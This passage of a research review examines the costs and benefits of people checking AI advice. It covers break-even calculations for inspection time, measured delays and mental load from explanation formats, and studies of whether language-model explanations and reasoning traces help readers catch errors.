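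The model is simplified. The AI's mistakes may fall on hard cases, which people would also find harder to redo, but a failed check may reveal part of the solution, so that redoing the case takes less than 60 seconds. The inspection times are also invented, and the time people spend on real explanations would have to be measured.

### When the extra accuracy is worth buying

In this example, accepting every AI answer gives the same 80% accuracy as working alone and takes almost no time, so the choice is between checking the answers and accepting them all unchecked.

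Checking raises accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, or 6.4 fewer errors per 100 cases. The quick inspection takes 20.8 seconds per case, so avoiding one error takes 20.8 / 0.064 = 325 seconds, or about five and a half minutes. With the slow inspection, avoiding one error takes about 17 minutes. If a wrong answer takes two minutes to correct later, the person should accept every answer without checking. If it takes ten minutes, only the quick inspection is worthwhile. If it takes an hour, both are.

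*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting a similar figure, the "break-even defect cost", whenever someone claims that AI saves time. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

Counting correct decisions per minute would hide this choice, because it treats all errors alike. Someone who accepts each recommendation in two seconds makes 24 correct decisions a minute, while someone who uses the quick check makes about 2.5.

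Checking improves accuracy only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, which in this model means:

(1 − a)rh > af(1 − h)

In the example, the person corrects 8 wrong answers out of 100 cases and changes 1.6 right ones to wrong ones. If the AI were right 90% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the gain would shrink to 2.2 points, and each avoided error would take about 14 minutes of checking, even with the quick check. Above about 95% accuracy, checking would make the results worse. A more accurate AI therefore needs a more reliable check, especially one that rarely leads people to reject right answers.

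Real people can do much worse than the person in the example. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations changed about 19 right answers to wrong ones per 100 cases and corrected only about nine wrong answers.

### How long to keep checking

The model so far treats a check as something with a fixed length, but people can look longer and find more errors. Lijo adds this by borrowing from the mathematics of searching for lost objects. The chance of finding an error that is present rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

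chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−checking time / average time to find an error)

Suppose that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair if someone finds it, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody does. A person who wants to minimise the total time should check only if the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = time to find / (cost if missed − cost of repair) = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

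Above the threshold, the best checking time is the average time to find an error multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. The table applies this to two error rates, and then to an AI whose errors are five times quicker to find:

| AI's error rate | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Work that still contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
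| 2% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 20% | 1 minute | 4.8 minutes | 0.17% |

Cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but just as many errors get through, because the person checks less. Making errors easier to find saves nearly as much time and also cuts the errors that get through by four-fifths. Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument that explanations should make answers easier to verify.

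An explanation that only makes the AI seem more reliable has the opposite effect. If the true error rate is 20% but the person believes it is 2%, they spend only 4.3 minutes checking. This seems to save about 12 minutes per task, including time not spent on repairs, but the extra errors result in a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

The model assumes a particular search curve, which affects the exact figures, and it assumes that people know the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 pieces of the AI's work and find no errors. Lijo tested some of the predictions with AI systems as the reviewers, but the predictions haven't been tested on people.

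### Reviewing longer pieces of work

The same calculation applies when an AI writes a report or completes a project. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, adds up the model's time, the expert's review time, and the time to do the work by hand multiplied by the chance that the result is not good enough. According to Lijo, OpenAI said when announcing the test that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once review and redoing were included, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

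Even if every result had been perfect, review time alone would have limited the gain to 3.6 times, which means reviewing took about 28% as long as doing the work. In the 60-second example, that would be about 17 seconds of inspection, well below the break-even point. The comparison somewhat understates the gain from using AI, because *GDPval* does not count the time people spend reviewing human work.

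When a task has many steps, checking it in stages can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied AI agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as shopping or editing an image. Letting people check at chosen points during the task reduced the total time by 13.5%, compared with one check at the end. People made more checks, but each took 38% less time because they had to consider only the latest steps, and they spent 22% less time redoing work. The saving was only about 2% when the error came in the middle of the task. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

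### Who pays for the checking

The person who checks an explanation is often not the one who suffers from an error. A worker paid by the case loses money by spending 20 seconds on a check, even if the employer would be happy to pay for that time. Time pressure can also discourage checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

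Holstein and colleagues tried to correct the incentives with bonuses. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept an AI's suggestion or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned the same 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for classifying images themselves when the AI was not confident.

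| Payment | Suggestions accepted without trying to solve the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay for every right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses changed people's behavior far more than their accuracy. Many people with the general bonus chose to solve an image but then entered the AI's answer, and some said they did it for the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people tend to do better than the AI. But that group also reported a higher mental load than people without a bonus and completed fewer images, averaging 23.6 instead of 25.4.

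## How much time and mental effort do explanations take?

Explanations often slow people down. In two experiments that timed several formats, they added roughly 4 to 12 seconds per decision. Their effect on mental effort is less consistent, and a few explanations have made a task quicker or less demanding. Measured times like these should replace the invented ones in the previous section's break-even calculation.

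### Three ways to measure the cost

Decision time runs from when a case appears on the screen to when the person answers. Software records it automatically, but the recorded time doesn't show whether the person was reading, thinking or interrupted. Researchers therefore have to decide what to do with very long times. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest X-rays, dropped every case that took more than two minutes, which removed 5.1% of the data. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced three decision times of more than five minutes with the same doctor's average. Rules like these remove interruptions, but they may also remove cases where someone struggled with a confusing explanation. Short times are ambiguous too, because people answer quickly both when a decision is easy and when they don't bother to check.

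The usual questionnaire for mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can report the six ratings separately or combine them into one score from 0 to 100. People normally fill it in after a whole block of cases, so researchers can't tell from it which case was tiring, or whether the explanation or the case itself made it so. Some studies use only part of the questionnaire. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked clinicians only about mental demand and stress, and they warn that such ratings may not match what people think or do.

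Eye tracking records where on the screen a person looks. Its basic unit is the fixation, a brief pause of the gaze on one spot. Many fixations can mean that someone is uncertain or can't find what they are looking for, and long ones can mean that something is hard to understand. But the count also depends on the equipment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded about 8 fixations per image with webcams and 19 with a dedicated device when doctors agreed with an AI's diagnosis. An explanation also gives people more to look at, so extra fixations don't necessarily mean harder thinking.

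Unlike times and error counts, eye tracking can show whether an inspector who missed a fault never looked at it or looked but failed to recognise it. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, used eye tracking to find out what people stop looking at when an explanation makes them faster.

### Seconds per decision

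*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest differences in time. For each of 15 university students, participants studied a table of grades, family background and debts, predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The analysis covered 283 participants, who saw either no explanation or one of three displays of the same information: coloured highlights on the table, a bar chart or a text.

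People with highlights took 1.9 times as long over the final choice as people without an explanation. Those with a bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and those with a text 4.0 times. The statistical model's baseline was about four seconds, so these times were roughly 8, 13 and 16 seconds. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for texts (2.7 to 5.9) overlaps heavily with the one for bar charts (2.1 to 4.9). The bar charts and texts also come from a second round of the study, with new participants and a different AI model, so the format may not account for all of the difference from highlights.

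Even so, people often barely read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this step. In the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received it missed it. This was the easiest case of the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read closely. Rushing also did not seem to make people less accurate. Final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases.

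Across all the displays, accuracy rose from 65.5% at the first choice to 72.3% at the final one. The texts and bar charts, which took the most time, also persuaded people most. When the AI disagreed with a person's first choice, a text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5, and a bar chart by 4.9. But people were not much better at knowing when to switch. Text readers with no previous experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

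The increase was smaller in proportion among doctors, whose task took longer to begin with. Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 X-rays under each of four conditions:

| What came with the AI's suggestion | Average time per X-ray | X-rays per hour at that pace |
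|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 seconds | 100 |
| Heatmap | 39.6 seconds | 91 |
| Text | 42.8 seconds | 84 |
| Heatmap and text | 43.1 seconds | 84 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. A doctor who is equally accurate with and without the heatmap and text would make about 16% fewer correct decisions per hour with them, because each decision would take longer.

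Within the overall figure, accuracy varied with the type and quality of the explanation. When the AI was wrong, doctors were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with a text explanation alone than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. Compared with the suggestion alone, the heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points when a mostly correct explanation came with right advice or a poor one came with wrong advice. When the two didn't match, as when a wrong diagnosis came with a sound description of the X-ray, explanations tended to make doctors less accurate. The extra seconds therefore improved accuracy only when the quality of the explanation reflected whether the advice was right.

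Not every explanation adds a measurable delay. In their experiment on income and reoffending, Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference in decision time between people who had no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation (p = 0.12), though they had not planned this analysis in advance. People did take 1.6 seconds longer on the income records, which listed more facts than the reoffending records, so the experiment would probably also have detected a delay of much more than a second from explanations. The explanations were short rules, so there was little to read, and some people may have ignored them. In comments afterwards, only 34 of the 100 people who had seen explanations described using the AI at all.

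### Eye movements and reported load

Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each doctor judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis but no explanation. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the features behind it and outlined them on the image. The doctors' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

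With 16 images per doctor, a gain of 2.8 points is less than one extra correct answer for every two doctors. Among the 25 doctors who took part on site, with the more precise eye tracker, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which could be due to chance in a group of that size. Also, the doctors always saw the explanations in the second session. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same as in the first, and they cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. But the doctors could still have become more used to the task and the AI by then, and the study had no group that repeated the task without explanations.

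These were the average numbers of fixations per image:

| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Doctors made about 17% more fixations with an explanation, and nearly 40% more when they disagreed with the AI. The average fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the explanation added less than a second of looking per image. Chanda and colleagues interpret the higher counts during disagreements as a sign of mental effort, and suggest that explanations may have directed this effort towards the AI's reasons without reducing it. However, difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking.

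Experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations than their junior colleagues, with or without explanations, which suggests that they knew where to look. But the explanations did not improve their accuracy any more or less than their junior colleagues'.

The layout of an explanation can also affect mental effort. Chu and colleagues had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 lung cases, such as early cancer or tuberculosis. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's file. They then saw the AI's diagnosis with an explanation in one of four formats and chose among three possible diagnoses.

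| Format | Average time | Reported load (NASA-TLX) | Trust (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 93.0 seconds | 6.87 | 4.05 | 97.3% |
| Flowchart | 105.7 seconds | 8.35 | 3.53 | 95.5% |
| Table | 88.2 seconds | 7.34 | 3.02 | 96.8% |
| Highlighted text | 91.7 seconds | 7.92 | 4.17 | 96.4% |

Flowcharts took the longest and had the highest mental load. Tables were the fastest on average, but decision trees had the lowest load. Eight of the 22 doctors liked highlighted text best, mostly because it was familiar and kept the full clinical context, although it had the second-highest load.

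Which format was quickest also depended on how often the AI made mistakes. With a more reliable AI, decision trees were quickest, at 79 seconds. With a less reliable one, they took 107 seconds, while the time for tables rose only from 85 to 91. The researchers suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the advice. They found no significant effect of format on accuracy, but doctors were right so often that an effect would have been hard to detect. Flowcharts were more tiring than decision trees, but the study had no condition without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either is more tiring than the diagnosis alone.

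More detail doesn't always feel more demanding. Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, examine breast ultrasound images and decide whether the tissue was healthy or contained a benign or malignant tumour. After ten images without AI, the clinicians judged ten more at each of four levels of detail:

- the AI's diagnosis
- the diagnosis and the probability of each of the three options
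- the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
- the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately

Mental demand did not change significantly at any level compared with the diagnosis alone. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the display first marked the tumour (p = 0.015), but the increase was smaller and not significant at the most detailed level. One result of this strength among six comparisons is weak evidence. Every clinician also saw the levels in the same order, so practice could have lowered mental demand as the displays became more complicated, and tiredness could have raised stress.

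Clinicians took longer over an image and trusted the AI less when its stated confidence was below 90%. It is unclear whether this caution helped, because the accuracy results are odd and hard to interpret. The researchers report a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high-confidence advice as significant, but an 8.7-point fall with low-confidence advice as not significant.

### When explanations save time or effort

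An explanation reduced reported effort in an experiment where people had to search for a solution. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people adjust a simulated machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. The machine had up to six settings, such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI recommended a value for each, but some were wrong. People had five attempts per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

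Participants cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation added. The explanation told them which settings to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others, for example a mass between 70 and 74 grams. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. On scales from 0 to 100, average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 and effort from 64.3 to 57.7. The format of the explanation (chart, list of rules or text) made no significant difference.

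The overall NASA-TLX score, however, did not change significantly. The separate ratings are more informative here. Mental demand, effort and frustration together fell by about 20 points, while people's ratings of their own performance, where a higher number meant a better result, rose by 17. If the overall score is an average of all the ratings, the better performance would be counted as extra load and would cancel most of that drop.

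The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about mental effort. First, the eggs without an explanation always came first, so people had more practice by the time they saw an explanation. The researchers gave every egg different values so that people couldn't reuse a solution, but participants would still have learned how the sliders worked. Second, people may have remembered the task as less demanding because they had succeeded at it. The researchers did not measure completion time, so we don't know whether the explanations also made the work faster.

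Explanations did speed up the work in the experiments by Müller and colleagues, which simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at pictures of chocolate moulds and decided whether any bar was faulty. They always knew whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half the experiment, they also saw a box around the place where the AI had supposedly found the fault.

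People decided faster with the boxes, and were more accurate when a box marked a real fault. They made more mistakes when the AI correctly classified a mould as faulty but put the box around an intact bar instead of the real fault. Eye tracking showed that this happened because people spent less time searching the rest of the mould when boxes were on the screen, and so looked at the actual fault less often. They should have spent some of the time they saved on checking. The effect varied widely between individuals.

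Researchers found the same problem much earlier with other kinds of visual markers, which were not then called explanations. Müller and colleagues describe a study of breast X-rays in which markers on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient had no cancer when there was a tumour elsewhere in the image. In another study, complete circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the marked area more than dashed circles did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. Markers that save the most searching may therefore be the most dangerous when they are in the wrong place.

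### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation adds or saves time depends partly on how much of the task it lets the person skip. In the chocolate factory, finding the fault was the hard part. The moulds were uniform, and any irregularity in a bar counted as a fault, so a box in the right place removed most of the work. A doctor who gets a text about an X-ray still has to examine the X-ray, so reading the text adds time. The egg explanations, like the boxes, narrowed down where to search. This fits Haag's argument that an explanation has to suit the task, and it helps explain why the Siemens workers, who were also looking for visible defects, were no slower with heatmaps.

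The amount of reading matters too. Text explanations took longest in the student experiment and took longer than heatmaps in the X-ray experiment, while the short rules used by Alufaisan and colleagues had no clear effect on time. But length can't be the only factor, because all three displays in the student experiment contained the same information, and highlights were much quicker to use than bar charts. Spillner and colleagues point out that the highlights were on a table people had already studied, whereas people had to find the relevant facts again in the chart. Placing an explanation on the object people are judging saves this step, though heatmaps on the X-rays still added 3.6 seconds.

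People also take less time when the AI agrees with them. In the student experiment, they took only 54% as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one, and the dermatologists made fewer fixations when they agreed with the AI. Explanations may therefore add very little time on average because people skip them when they expect to learn nothing. This is efficient when the person and the AI are both right. But because people are least likely to read an explanation when they agree with the AI, they can miss their last chance to notice a mistake they both made.

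The X-ray study was an exception. Kayser and colleagues found that agreement with the AI made no significant difference to time. Two features of the design might explain this. The doctors saw the AI's suggestion together with the X-ray, so many may have had no firm view of their own for it to confirm. They also had to rate how useful the explanation was after each case, which the researchers asked partly to make them engage with it. Doctors at work would not have to do this, and might read less.

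These reasons are plausible, but they come from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. None of the studies separately measured the time people spent on an explanation and the work it saved them. To test the reasons directly, researchers could give the same people two tasks, one where the hard part is finding something and one where it is judging what they have found. They would predict beforehand on which task a given explanation would save time.

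### What short sessions can't show about fatigue

Few of these experiments resemble a day's work. The egg experiment took about 25 minutes, and some of the others deliberately kept participants from getting tired. Chanda and colleagues used 16 images, which took 10 to 12 minutes, because dermatologists in a pilot study became fatigued when judging more than 20. Kayser and colleagues made doctors take a three-minute break after every 20 X-rays and offered them a guided meditation. Chu and colleagues let doctors rest for three minutes after every five patients. These precautions are sensible in a comparison of displays, since fatigue would make the results harder to interpret, but an employer might want to know about that fatigue.

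Small increases in time and effort add up over a shift. At the pace in the X-ray study, a doctor who read 200 X-rays with a heatmap and text would spend 24 minutes more than a doctor who saw only the suggestion. A slight increase in mental demand might be too small for a questionnaire to detect after 20 cases but still matter after 200.

The time and effort each case takes could also change during the day. With practice, people might learn which part of an explanation is worth reading and get through it faster. Tired people might stop reading it and accept the advice, or take longer because they find it hard to concentrate. Since reading time falls both when people become more practiced and when they stop reading, researchers would have to track how many of the AI's wrong recommendations people still catch in the last hours of a shift, with and without explanations.

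## Do written explanations from language models help people catch errors?

Written explanations from language models have helped people catch errors in some tasks but not in others. Cohen and colleagues found the sharpest contrast, between visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law-school admission test. With a written explanation, people did far better on the logic questions than with the AI's answer alone, but no better on the puzzles.

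### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. In the three-step experiment described earlier, people's accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answer, but not after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's and found that explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people were right in 33.7% of cases both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, which people saw in the other half of the session.

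In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles in one of five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. People who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though the difference across the four displays was not quite significant (p = 0.055). People with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 75.8% for people with probabilities. Accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for the groups with AI, with no significant differences between the displays.

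The displays also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a neural network trained on these puzzles supplied the probabilities. The researchers picked puzzles for each display so that its AI would get exactly six right, which means the groups may have seen different puzzles. The probabilities were often spread over several options, which gave people a sign that the network was uncertain.

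Eighty students in four groups of 20 each answered ten logic questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question and was again right on six of the ten.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

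ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone, compared with an average gain of about one point in Haag's meta-analysis. People accepted more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. However, they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Probabilities did not help here, probably because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

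A gain this large from only 20 people per group should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The best group scored above the AI's 60%, but nobody answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that this group did better than people working alone.

The content of the explanations may matter as much as who wrote them. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, including how each related to the argument in the question. Readers who doubted the recommended option could therefore use the explanations to judge the other three, whereas an explanation justifying only the recommended option would not have helped them find a better one.

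Cohen and colleagues suggest another reason for the contrast between the tasks. Readers can compare a logic question directly with its explanation because both are text, while they have to turn a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes and positions. But the two experiments also used different models, questions and kinds of explanation, and the researchers accept that they can't tell which difference mattered.

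### The text that chatbots add to factual answers

Chatbots almost always include supporting details in their answers. This is probably because they are trained on human ratings, which tend to favour longer answers, according to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when ChatGPT's statements contradicted one another, and they looked for sources to confirm the details.

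The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people, having registered their analysis plan beforehand. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each of its responses was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw responses with different combinations of these features. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so they read like real output.

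Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. With either explanations or sources, people were more confident in their final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question. That is a drawback because a follow-up question can expose a mistake.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This finding is less certain than the findings on explanations and sources, because the researchers did not add the contradictions at random. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain them, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. An earlier and much smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues also found that inconsistencies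 reduced overreliance.

### More persuasive text

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues on incomes and exam results, described earlier, people's accuracy did not differ significantly whether they saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with any of three styles of written explanation. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often, and to be less accurate, as the text became more persuasive. This should happen if fluent writing sways people regardless of its content.

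People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. They also followed it more often with a moderately persuasive explanation, but that increase was not quite significant. Reliance fell when the explanation was extremely persuasive, possibly because its exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off.

An unplanned analysis suggests why the extra reliance did not improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Of the 80 people who saw each display, 24 were more accurate than the AI with the prediction alone, 25 with neutral text, 18 with persuasive text and 19 with extremely persuasive text. These differences could be due to chance.

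Extremely persuasive text also led to the slowest decisions. The explanation appeared word by word, and timing started only once the last word appeared, so the recorded times leave out most of the reading.

Participants could check the text's facts about the student against a table on the screen, but nothing on the screen showed whether those facts made the student likely to pass.

### Judging answers that people can't check

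Palod and colleagues chose a setting in which people could not easily verify the answer. They gave school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, but close enough to school science that they could follow an explanation. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

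| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by four. These figures show a weaker effect than their conclusion suggests, which is that both kinds of text persuade people whether or not the answer is right. They also measured "false trust", the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw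 no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% with the four kinds of text.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, at a rate seven percentage points lower than when they saw the answer alone. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance with so few judgements. The result justifies a larger experiment on two-sided explanations.

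The quality of a trace may have helped people who couldn't solve the problem judge whether the answer was right. Participants called 43.5% of the traces unhelpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and they accepted only 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces. Most of those answers were wrong. People lose this clue if the model writes equally well when it is wrong.

People rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model wrote those arguments after the answer was set.

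The effect of the text also depended on what people knew. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were most accurate with no explanation, at 80.0%. When they said they could not solve the problem, they were right 46.7% of the time without an explanation, slightly worse than guessing, and 58.9% of the time with a trace. These figures are also based on small numbers of judgements.

### Which flaws do readers notice in a reasoning trace?

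In principle, a reader can find the step in a reasoning trace where the model went wrong. Traces often leave out what produced the answer, as explained in an earlier section, but even an unfaithful trace could contain a visible mistake.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such mistakes. They recruited 800 people online and showed each person one case: a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning for each case. The researchers then left some of these explanations unchanged and added one flaw to each of the others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

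An omission left out a step that the conclusion needed. In an invented example, the trace might go from "the man is leaving the shop with a bag" to "this is theft" without a step showing that he had not paid. A contradiction made one step conflict with another, and a hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
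|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but fewer than half of the omissions. To notice an omission, readers have to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

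The 39.4% figure may understate how attentive readers were, because some may have noticed a gap but thought it too obvious to count as an error. But the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. People who use a chatbot at work aren't asked this, and would probably notice fewer flaws of every kind.

People who missed a flaw rated the reasoning much like sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. Those who reported the flaw averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. People who agreed more with the verdict tended to report fewer errors, but this doesn't show that agreeing made them careless, since finding an error is also a good reason to disagree.

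Park and colleagues also varied the tone, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to make some traces hedged, and "definitely" and "it is evident that" to make others confident. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages of reported errors appear to include traces without flaws, because the three flawed kinds alone would average about 58%. So a confident tone may have led people to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss some real errors.

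AI reviewers caught only some of the errors in the reasoning. Six models given the same question as the human participants found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% of the omissions, but it also flagged half of the sound traces as flawed.

### Do longer or tidier traces help people find the faulty step?

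Developers can make a reasoning trace look more orderly by having the model write a plan first or divide the problem into parts. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six trace formats with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the traces, which covered arithmetic problems, logic problems and factual questions that required several pieces of evidence. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some of the traces.

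| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound traces | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plain steps, with a score for agreement between several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

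Plain steps worked best on both measures of error detection. The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding the error. This format gives readers more text to compare, and the plan may make the solution look correct before they have checked it.

Explanations that divided the problem into smaller ones helped readers find the error nearly as well as plain steps did, but readers also raised more false alarms. Participants most often chose this format as the one that made errors easy to locate. Lim and colleagues see a mismatch between preference and performance because of the false alarms, but participants were nearly right about which format helped them locate errors.

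The experiment is too small to rank the formats reliably. Each person looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats, so each row of the table depends on about 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed traces. The gap in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems is about three people. The two plain-step formats differed mainly in the agreement score, but people's results for finding the error were 22 points apart. The score may have reassured readers, but chance could explain much of the gap.

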